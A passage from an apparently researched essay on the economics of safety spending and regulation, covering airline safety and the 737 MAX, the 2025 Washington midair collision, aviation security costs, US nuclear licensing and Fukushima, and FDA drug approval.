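Better data would not settle what caused the improvement, either. Jet engines, radar, simulators and crash investigations all improved over the same decades, and airlines buy new planes, which are also safer, largely to save fuel. Because rules follow crashes, spending tends to rise after bad years, so a simple comparison could make safety spending look like a cause of accidents. Accidents are also so rare that even large effects are hard to detect. The airlines in Rose's sample averaged one fatal accident every six years.

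### What the market does on its own

Airlines might have invested as much in safety without a regulator if passengers and investors punished unsafe airlines. Insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash but not the loss of customers, so any market discipline would have to come from that loss. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, tested for it by comparing demand for an airline's flights after an accident with the demand otherwise expected. They found little or no loss of demand before 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards.

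*Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, reports that accidents reduced an airline's market value by a small but statistically significant amount, $4.5 million on average. The temporary loss of demand was larger, about 15% of a month's revenue or $40 million for an average jet airline, though an airline that carries fewer passengers also saves some costs. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss to society is $1 billion. The average fall in market value, even tripled to allow for inflation since the 1980s, is a little over 1% of that. Crashes hurt airlines, but far too little to make them take the full harm into account.

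Rose examined whether airlines become less safe when money is short. The study covered 35 US airlines over 30 years and related each airline's annual accident count to its operating margin the year before. Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash also reduces profits. Rose controlled for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

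An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is not very precise (a coefficient of −0.97 with a standard error of 0.54), but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the association arises only because some airlines have good managers who deliver both profits and safety.

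The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Among the largest it was close to zero, although the accident data could not rule out an equally strong link at airlines of all sizes. The difference was clear in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, when a margin one point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines and somewhat more incidents at large ones. Incident reports are weaker evidence, because a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes. Rose suggested that the link may be weaker at large airlines because they have easier access to money or because the FAA watches them more closely.

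A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their results were either far better or far worse than their recent performance, according to BYU News. Each 10% deviation from the profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One reading is that managers cut corners when a small saving would let them hit their target, and stop when the target is out of reach. The two studies disagree about airlines in serious financial trouble, but both found that safety varies with a firm's finances, which would not happen if regulation completely determined the level of safety.

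### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX exposed a weakness in the graded system, which works only if the manufacturer rates the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

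Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds. That rating allowed Boeing to design MCAS to rely on one sensor. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more power to move the tail without a full new safety assessment.

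In October 2018 a false sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, until the plane dived into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, a long-standing practice that saves the agency from hiring thousands of specialists. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work under the supervision of some 45 FAA staff. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The House transportation committee's 2020 report described a programme under constant pressure over cost and schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training, so the company had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

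Regulators grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the US. In January 2020 Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, and the total later passed $20 billion, excluding cancelled orders. At the $10 million per life that officials would use, the deaths amount to about $3.5 billion, so Boeing lost several times that. This is very different from what Borenstein and Zimmerman found for airlines. The main reason is the grounding, which meant that passengers did not have to tell a MAX from an older 737 to avoid flying on one.

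A bill of that size should have made Boeing careful if its managers had expected it, but they seem not to have thought the crashes likely. In late 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of the work it delegates, another case of rules being tightened after people had died. While the plane was still grounded, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that complying with new rules would add to the cost of the crashes.

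### Air traffic control and the Washington collision

The FAA's own operations have no competitor or outside regulator and depend on Congress for funding. By the mid-2020s the agency had about 3,000 fewer controllers than it wanted. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 138 systems that the FAA uses to control air traffic and judged over 100 of them unsustainable or inadequate, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*. Replacements for many of them were a decade or more away.

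On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The investigation only partly supported the common view that a shortage of controllers was to blame. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the tower was below its target staffing but had enough people on duty that night to handle helicopters and airplanes separately. The supervisor had left the two jobs combined, and about 90 seconds before the collision, one controller was responsible for seven airplanes and five helicopters. The helicopter crew said twice that they could see the jet, and the controller left it to them to stay clear. The controller also told them to pass behind the jet, but a blocked transmission cut off that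 instruction.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its list of causes with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review the route regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, as it had over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The helicopter was flying above the maximum altitude for its route, partly because the Army had not ensured that pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. An arrival rate that regularly strained the tower's staff was a contributing factor.

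The accident counts against the view that aviation learns from near misses, because the FAA already had the data. The NTSB counted more than 15,000 occasions from October 2021 to December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came close near the airport, including 85 when they were very close. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA did not analyse such data sufficiently or act in time, and local controllers had also raised concerns. The jet's collision-warning device worked as designed, but it does not give pilots instructions to climb or descend at such low altitudes. Newer equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had recommended this equipment before, but only the FAA could require it, and it had not.

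In July 2025 Congress approved $12.5 billion for air traffic control. Flying's *$12.5B Slotted for ATC Revamp After Congress Approves Federal Budget* lists items including $4.75 billion for telecommunications and other systems, $3 billion for radar, $1.9 billion for a new control centre and $100 million for training technology. The 2026 budget separately lets the FAA hire 2,500 controllers. The old equipment needed replacing, but better radar would not have moved the helicopter route or made anyone read the reports of close encounters. The accident made it politically possible to pay to fix a problem that auditors had already described, and only part of the money addresses what the investigators found.

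The U.S. Department of Transportation called the $12.5 billion a down payment. In November 2026 the White House was still pressing Congress for another $30 billion for airports and air traffic control (Ryan, *White House Renews Push for $30 Billion ATC Plan*, 2026). Within days, after a nationwide halt to departures, the request for air traffic control had risen to $50 billion (ABC News, *Duffy asked for $50B for air traffic control after ground stop*, 2026).

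### Security after September 11

A visible disaster can also lead to too much spending. FAA safety rules have mostly been cheap for each year of life they save, but security measures have not always been. The hijackings of September 11, 2001, led the US government to put armed air marshals on some flights and to require stronger cockpit doors. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimated what each measure cost per life saved.

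They assumed that without new security, an attack like September 11 would happen every ten years, causing an average of about 300 deaths a year. They assumed that screening and intelligence would remove half of this risk, and they divided the other half equally among passengers and crew who fight back, strengthened doors, and air marshals. Each of these three would therefore remove 16.7% of the risk if present on every flight. But marshals were on perhaps one flight in ten, which reduces their share to 1.67%.

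The doors therefore save 50 lives a year for $40 million, or $800,000 per life, and passengers who fight back add no cost. The marshals save five lives a year for $900 million, or $180 million per life, including the value of the seats they occupy.

The percentages are judgments, and the equal split among the three measures is arbitrary, but the conclusion about marshals holds even if these assumptions change a lot. If screening and intelligence prevented nothing, marshals would still cost $90 million per life saved. If marshals on board always stopped a hijacking and nothing else ever did, the figure would be $30 million. A more serious objection is that the calculation counts only deaths and leaves out the enormous economic damage such an attack would do. But even if each attack cost $200 billion, or $20 billion a year on average, preventing 1.67% of that annual loss would be worth about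 $330 million a year, well under half of what the marshals cost.

Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, later did a similar analysis for bombs that passengers carry on board, this time counting economic losses. They put total US spending on aviation security at about $10 billion a year, and assumed one undeterred attempt every six or seven years and a loss of $25 billion if it succeeded. For each dollar spent, air marshals returned two cents of benefit, officers who watched passengers for suspicious behaviour returned five, and checkpoint screening, the most expensive measure at $3.5 billion a year, returned 15. Police and FBI work returned 69 cents, which Stewart and Mueller accepted because they allowed costs of up to three times the benefit when the risk was so uncertain.

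The estimate for checkpoints is much less certain than the one for marshals. It assumes screeners have a 30% chance of stopping a bomber, while a former chief risk officer of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, put the chance at 75% to 85%. The authors also simply split the cost evenly between stopping attackers and deterring them. If the checkpoints deter nearly all would-be bombers, there could be far more attempts without screening than the one every six or seven years that the authors assumed.

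## Nuclear power: spending driven by regulation and fear of accidents

Serious reactor accidents are much rarer than airline crashes, so nuclear regulators could not rely on learning from each accident as it happened. They had to imagine accidents that had never happened, estimate their likelihood, and make utilities pay for protection in advance. In the United States, the first agency to do this was also responsible for promoting reactors.

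### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the task of both encouraging and regulating the industry. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a close alliance between the utilities, the AEC and its congressional oversight committee, all of which gained from building more plants.

The AEC knew that the inherent hazard was large. In 1957 its researchers estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor, with nothing to contain the release, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. An update in the mid-1960s produced higher estimates, but the AEC did not publish it until 1973.

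Safety research competed for money with reactor development inside the same AEC division. Safety's share of the budget depended on Milton Shaw, who ran the division from 1964 to 1973 and whose main task was to develop a new reactor. He thought ordinary water-cooled reactors were already safe enough and gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. In the early 1960s, the AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. The reactor's first such test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978, when the country already had about 70 commercial reactors.

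Loss of coolant is dangerous because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe bursts, emergency pumps have to flood the core before it melts. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model, and about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but utilities were relying on calculations that nobody had tested at full scale.

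The AEC issued interim rules, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, attacked them. In January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings, which lasted about eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Some of the AEC's own experts shared the critics' doubts, and opponents accused the agency of suppressing information and intimidating staff who disagreed. The final rules lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The AEC also applied them to plants that already had licences, which Benson notes was rare for a major new requirement.

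### The turn around 1970

By then regulation was becoming stricter. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to assess each plant's environmental effects itself. Licensing stopped for about 18 months. In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry audience not to expect the agency to fight the industry's battles.

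Benson measured how long the AEC and its successor took to process each licence. Before the ruling, a construction permit took 14 months on average and an operating licence 21 months. For applications filed after it, the averages were 33 and 82 months. The ruling cannot have caused all of the increase, because reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, and reviews of operating licences kept lengthening long after the AEC had learned to write environmental assessments.

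The economist Linda Cohen found in 1979 that hearing officers had rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that opponents of nuclear power raised in hearings. Yet reviews took about 11 months longer when opponents raised the risk of accidents. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the regulators' own uncertainty about whether the reactors were safe.

The cooling hearings had damaged the AEC's credibility, and Congress abolished the agency. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and wrote hundreds of new requirements,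 including ones for control rooms and operator training.

The US nuclear industry was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident, which is often blamed for ending its growth. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

### What the rules cost

Construction can account for as much as 80% of the lifetime cost of energy from a nuclear plant, according to the National Academies, so stricter safety rules mainly raise construction costs. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less to build in 2010 dollars, while those begun ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

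Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to find out why construction costs rose. They first looked at 107 US plants and found that the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design generally did not lower the cost. For three of the four standard designs that US utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

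They then broke the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The other 28% came from direct costs, meaning the equipment, materials and labour that went into the physical plant. A government cost database attributed the rise in indirect costs to new safety rules, the industry's rushed reaction to them, constant redesign, rework and low morale, but it has no figures for each cause.

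To get figures, the team modelled a single structure, the containment building. Leaving out indirect costs, the cost of each material in it, per unit of generating capacity, is

(V / Q) · (f · p + w / v)

where V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's capacity, f the fraction of the volume that the material fills, p its price, w the hourly wage, and v the volume that a worker puts in place per hour. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but v fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. At unchanged wages, that raises the labour cost by two-thirds for steel and doubles it for concrete. Between 1987 and 2017 the design itself changed. A new cooling system that works without pumps needed a free-standing steel shell, five times as thick as the old steel liner, and this period produced 80% of the whole increase.

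Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and rules that directly interfered with construction. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, and the remaining 40% from other problems on site, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

The well-known 30% figure applies only to the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3–4% of a plant's total cost. People often misquote it. The Institute for Progress, for example, says regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in the cost of whole plants. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement about how to divide lost productivity among several causes. Even for the containment building, it probably understates what safety cost, because safety was one of the reasons for the redesign.

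Others put much more of the blame on regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* describes two jumps in cost, each after a major change in the rules. Plants completed under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took over two years longer. In the second jump, plants that were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), which uses the same data. These figures exclude interest, so they don't reflect the cost of borrowing for longer.

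The new requirements seem to explain little of that second jump. By one estimate that the Institute for Progress cites, they added about 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of materials. Much of the rest probably came from rule changes during construction, which forced crews to tear out finished work, wait for engineers to approve new drawings, and rebuild. A 1980 survey of workers at nuclear sites found that such problems and poor organization took up nearly 75% of their working hours. When workers install, remove and reinstall a pipe, the spending looks like a large safety investment in the utility's accounts, though only the last installation can make the plant safer.

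Costs were rising well before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not start the rise. That early rise is the main objection to blaming regulation, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the rules were multiplying too. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

A better objection is that the early prices were misleading. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, badly underestimated what they would cost to build, and kept quiet about their losses, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*. Part of the later increase was therefore a correction of prices that had been too low. Utilities also slowed or abandoned plants in the 1970s and 1980s because interest rates were high and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast.

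South Korea's experience suggests that reactors do not have to become more expensive. Its first commercial reactor cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, and the ones it began in 1997 cost about $1,700. Pielke credits the country's repeated use of one design, centralized management and stable rules. However, nobody outside the industry has audited the Korean figures, and in 2012 a scandal over the certification of parts delayed several plants. Some of the savings may have come from checks that suppliers faked.

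The evidence is consistent with regulation playing a large role in the cost of US nuclear plants, mostly because the rules kept changing. No study has isolated regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant.

### Whether the spending bought safety

Benson also asked whether reactors that went through longer reviews were safer. Benson measured safety by the number of reports that each of 115 reactors filed with the NRC every month from 1984 to 2020. Operators must report events such as emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and breaches of operating limits. Benson compared reactors in the same year, controlling for age, size, the builders' experience, local politics and other differences.

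A 1% longer operating-licence review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports, with estimates ranging from 0.27% to 0.51% across several versions of the model. The average review became 3.9 times as long after Calvert Cliffs. An increase of that size would be associated with about 42% fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. Utilities applied for operating licences while they were still building, so a long review may partly reflect slow construction. The data could also understate the benefit of longer reviews, because a badly built plant may attract more scrutiny and still perform worse. Most reported events are minor and may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown, which is the main reason for the reviews.

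The other parts of the licensing process showed no such link. Operators did not file fewer reports for reactors whose construction permits had taken longer, whose safety documents had been amended more often, or where state governments had intervened more. Benson suspects that states mostly objected to a plant's location, because people nearby could not evacuate, and not to its design.

Safety also depends on what operators have to gain from it. From the late 1990s, utilities sold or transferred about half of US reactors to other companies or their own subsidiaries, which sell electricity at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared these reactors before and after the change with reactors that stayed with regulated utilities.

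| Measure | Change after the transfer | Change for a given amount of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The second column matters because the reactors also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong. The estimates in the first column are imprecise, but for shutdowns and enforcement actions they rule out an increase of more than about 6%.

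Hausman explains the pattern by the cost of downtime. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day offline loses a lot of revenue. A regulated utility could often pass that loss on to customers, but the new owners could not, so they gained more from maintenance that kept the reactor both safe and running. The argument is weaker for catastrophic accidents, because US law caps what operators owe the public.

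Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give little reason to think the transfers made reactors less safe, and only weak evidence that the transfers improved safety.

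Operators also have a reason to care about the safety of one another's reactors, because an accident at any of them might lead the government to close them all. After Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and give the company's chief executive a confidential rating. A poor rating can raise the plant's insurance premium.

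The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then complained directly to the company's board, and the top executives left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, took this as evidence that INPO needed the regulator's power behind it.

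Benson found that the typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, a clear improvement and a far larger change than the one associated with longer reviews. INPO's share of the improvement is unknown because every US operator belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group. Its inspections also overlapped with NRC supervision, experience and the changes of ownership.

### Gross disproportion and the ratchet

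In the basic model of safety spending, an operator stops when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. British law requires nuclear operators to go further and reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

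No court has fixed the ratio. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests that costs should exceed benefits by a factor of about two for low risks to the public, about three for workers and about ten for high risks before an operator can refuse. If the factor is D, the best amount to spend in the basic model becomes

s = ln(D · k · p₀ · L) / k

For the technology with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, cutting the expected yearly loss tenfold, from $20 million to $2 million, raises yearly safety spending from $32 million to $78 million. Society pays $46 million more to avoid $18 million of harm, which is not worthwhile if the estimates are right. Defenders of such spending usually argue that the estimates may be badly wrong, and that a large nuclear accident does harm beyond the deaths it causes, including public dread.

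In the US, operators must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Since the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to show that most new requirements for existing plants would substantially improve safety at a justified cost. It may ignore cost when it considers a measure necessary for adequate protection.

Standards of this kind can ratchet upward. Once one plant adopts a precaution, inspectors can treat it as good practice and ask why other plants have not done the same. Removing a precaution is harder, as HSE does not let an operator drop one merely because the saving would outweigh the added risk. Critics, including the Mackinac Center in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Is Killing Nuclear Energy*, argue that regulators' incentives also push standards upward, since regulators get no credit when a plant runs smoothly but are blamed when one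 fails.

Jack Devanney, an engineer and critic of the NRC, makes the stronger claim that ALARA lets regulators absorb any saving the industry makes. He argues that if a cheaper reactor leaves money to spare, more protection becomes "reasonable", so nuclear power can never become cheap. This could happen if regulators judged what is reasonable by what a company can afford, but it should not happen under a proper test of gross disproportion, which compares the cost of protection with the harm avoided. The result of that test, however, depends on the estimate of harm. Regulators generally assume that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose even at very low doses, where studies can't detect any effect, so any further cut in dose counts as preventing some harm.

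Excessive spending on nuclear safety can also cause deaths if it leads utilities to burn coal instead. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that the US could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths if reactors had continued to replace fossil fuels after Three Mile Island. This estimate is probably much too high, because it is based on an old goal of 1,000 US plants by 2000, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident. But even a small fraction of it would be far more deaths than nuclear accidents have caused.

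### Fukushima

The industry has also spent too little on an obvious danger. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's north-east coast sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, and the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded the electrical equipment and nearly all the emergency generators, cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

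TEPCO had been warned of the tsunami risk. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers used the panel's assumptions to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers learned that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. They asked an engineering society to study the question further and built nothing in the meantime.

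By 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion. If the wall had cost ¥50 billion, building it would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than about 0.2% over the plant's remaining life. A manager who thought the panel had only one chance in ten of being right would still have faced a risk of about 0.6%, three times that threshold. The price was not unusual for the industry. Around 1990 the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania spent about $100 million on one extra emergency generator, according to Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*.

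A wall based on the 2008 calculation might not have stopped the actual wave, which hit the site along a broader front. Watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have been cheaper and quicker to install, and might have kept the cooling systems running. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres mainly because its owner had built it on higher ground.

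Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers were at fault. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to act. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, partly because it did not consider the 2002 warning reliable enough to require shutting the plant down. That may be sound law, but watertight doors cost far less than a shutdown, and much weaker evidence is enough to justify them.

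Japan's regulator should have insisted, but it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The AEC had similarly both regulated and promoted nuclear power in the US. Japan separated the two roles in 2012.

### The US overhaul since May 2025

The US government has moved to loosen and speed up regulation. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. The order also requires the agency to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose.

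The first large change came in March 2026 with a rule that created an optional licensing route for advanced reactors. The rule relies more on calculated accident probabilities and less on detailed prescriptions. It does not use the term ALARA, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes, but general radiation limits still apply. In October the NRC decided that applicants could reuse test data from reactors built under Energy Department and military programmes.

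The NRC published a rule on November 3 that sets deadlines for hearings in which members of the public contest a licence. The most complex hearings must finish within 18 months, and simpler ones within 12 or six. Hearings will also start before the NRC's staff have completed their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Two weeks later the NRC moved to restrict its independent committee of safety experts to "novel or noteworthy" issues. That change takes effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections.

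Supporters include reactor developers, the Heritage Foundation and Joe Dominguez, head of the largest US nuclear operator. When Trump signed the order, Dominguez said that companies waste time "answering silly questions, not the important ones". The NRC says applicants must still meet the same safety standards. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, told the agency that reusing military data could bypass independent civilian review, because some of the data may be secret and military programmes may accept different risks.

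The NRC is also losing people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. Benson's result is a reason to worry about faster reviews by fewer and less experienced people, although it comes from an older system in which utilities started building before they had finished the design.

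The savings are uncertain too. The NRC estimates that narrowing the expert committee's work will save about $390,000 a year. The two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the only ones that US companies have both started and finished this century, cost about $35 billion. Pielke reports that the overruns came from faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and inexperienced workers. Quicker hearings would not fix these problems. Pielke instead proposes requiring regulators to find a substantial hazard before changing the design of a plant under construction. This would deal more directly with the rework that made reactors so expensive in the 1970s and 1980s.

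## Pharmaceuticals: spending required before sale

A drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and that it works before it can sell the drug and earn money from it. US utilities in the 1970s, by contrast, were often halfway through building a reactor when regulators changed what it had to include. Congress created the drug approval system in two steps, each after a disaster.

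### The elixir and thalidomide

In 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that people already took safely as tablets. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the law required neither.

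Massengill's "elixir" killed 105 people, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The agency's only legal ground for seizing the drug was that an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not, so it could not have seized the product if Massengill had called it a "solution".

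A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

This law kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, off the US market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked its sale because she thought the company had not tested it enough. But the law hardly regulated experimental use. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to some 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten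 deformed babies whose mothers had taken tablets from US sources, and the FDA links 17 births to the drug.

Both houses of Congress passed new amendments unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and they had to report side effects after approval. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. The largest change required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked.

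Thalidomide was a poor argument for requiring proof that a drug works, because it did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive new drugs of doubtful value, and wanted the rule mainly to stop patients wasting money. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that it would have become law without the thalidomide scare. The disaster therefore led to much more spending on testing, but a large part of it went to testing whether drugs work, which had not been the problem with thalidomide.

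### What companies pay for

Seidman uses one company, Parke-Davis, to show how quickly the paperwork grew. Its application for one drug in 1938 had 27 pages, another in 1958 had 430, and one for an anaesthetic in 1968 had about 72,000.

Before selling a drug, a company has to produce evidence of its safety at its own expense, and the FDA can keep the drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. The company therefore cannot get ahead of its rivals by skipping the trials. This gives companies a strong reason to finish their safety work, and to finish it quickly, because patents usually run for 20 years from filing and each year of testing shortens the period of protected sales. Some proposals to license AI models before release would copy this arrangement.

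Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the cost of each stage from contracts for thousands of trials between 2000 and 2018. For a drug that reaches the market, the average outlay in 2018 dollars is:

| Stage | Main purpose | Typical size | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Find toxic effects and a starting dose | No human subjects | $11.8 million |
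| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in people | 2 trials of about 50 people | $7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects | 2 trials of about 235 | $21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | Prove benefit and find the commoner side effects | 3 trials of about 630 | $89.3 million |
| FDA review | Judge the evidence | None | $2.6 million |
| Phase 4, after approval | Find rarer or slower side effects, test new uses | 2 trials of about 710 | $40.9 million |

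Only the first two stages are mainly about safety, and they account for 11% of the $172.7 million total. Phase 3 accounts for more than half. It is expensive because many patients are needed to distinguish a small benefit from chance, but those patients also reveal side effects that 50 volunteers could not. A defensible estimate of the safety share of a drug's development cost could therefore be 11% or several times as high, depending on how much of Phase 3 is counted as safety spending.

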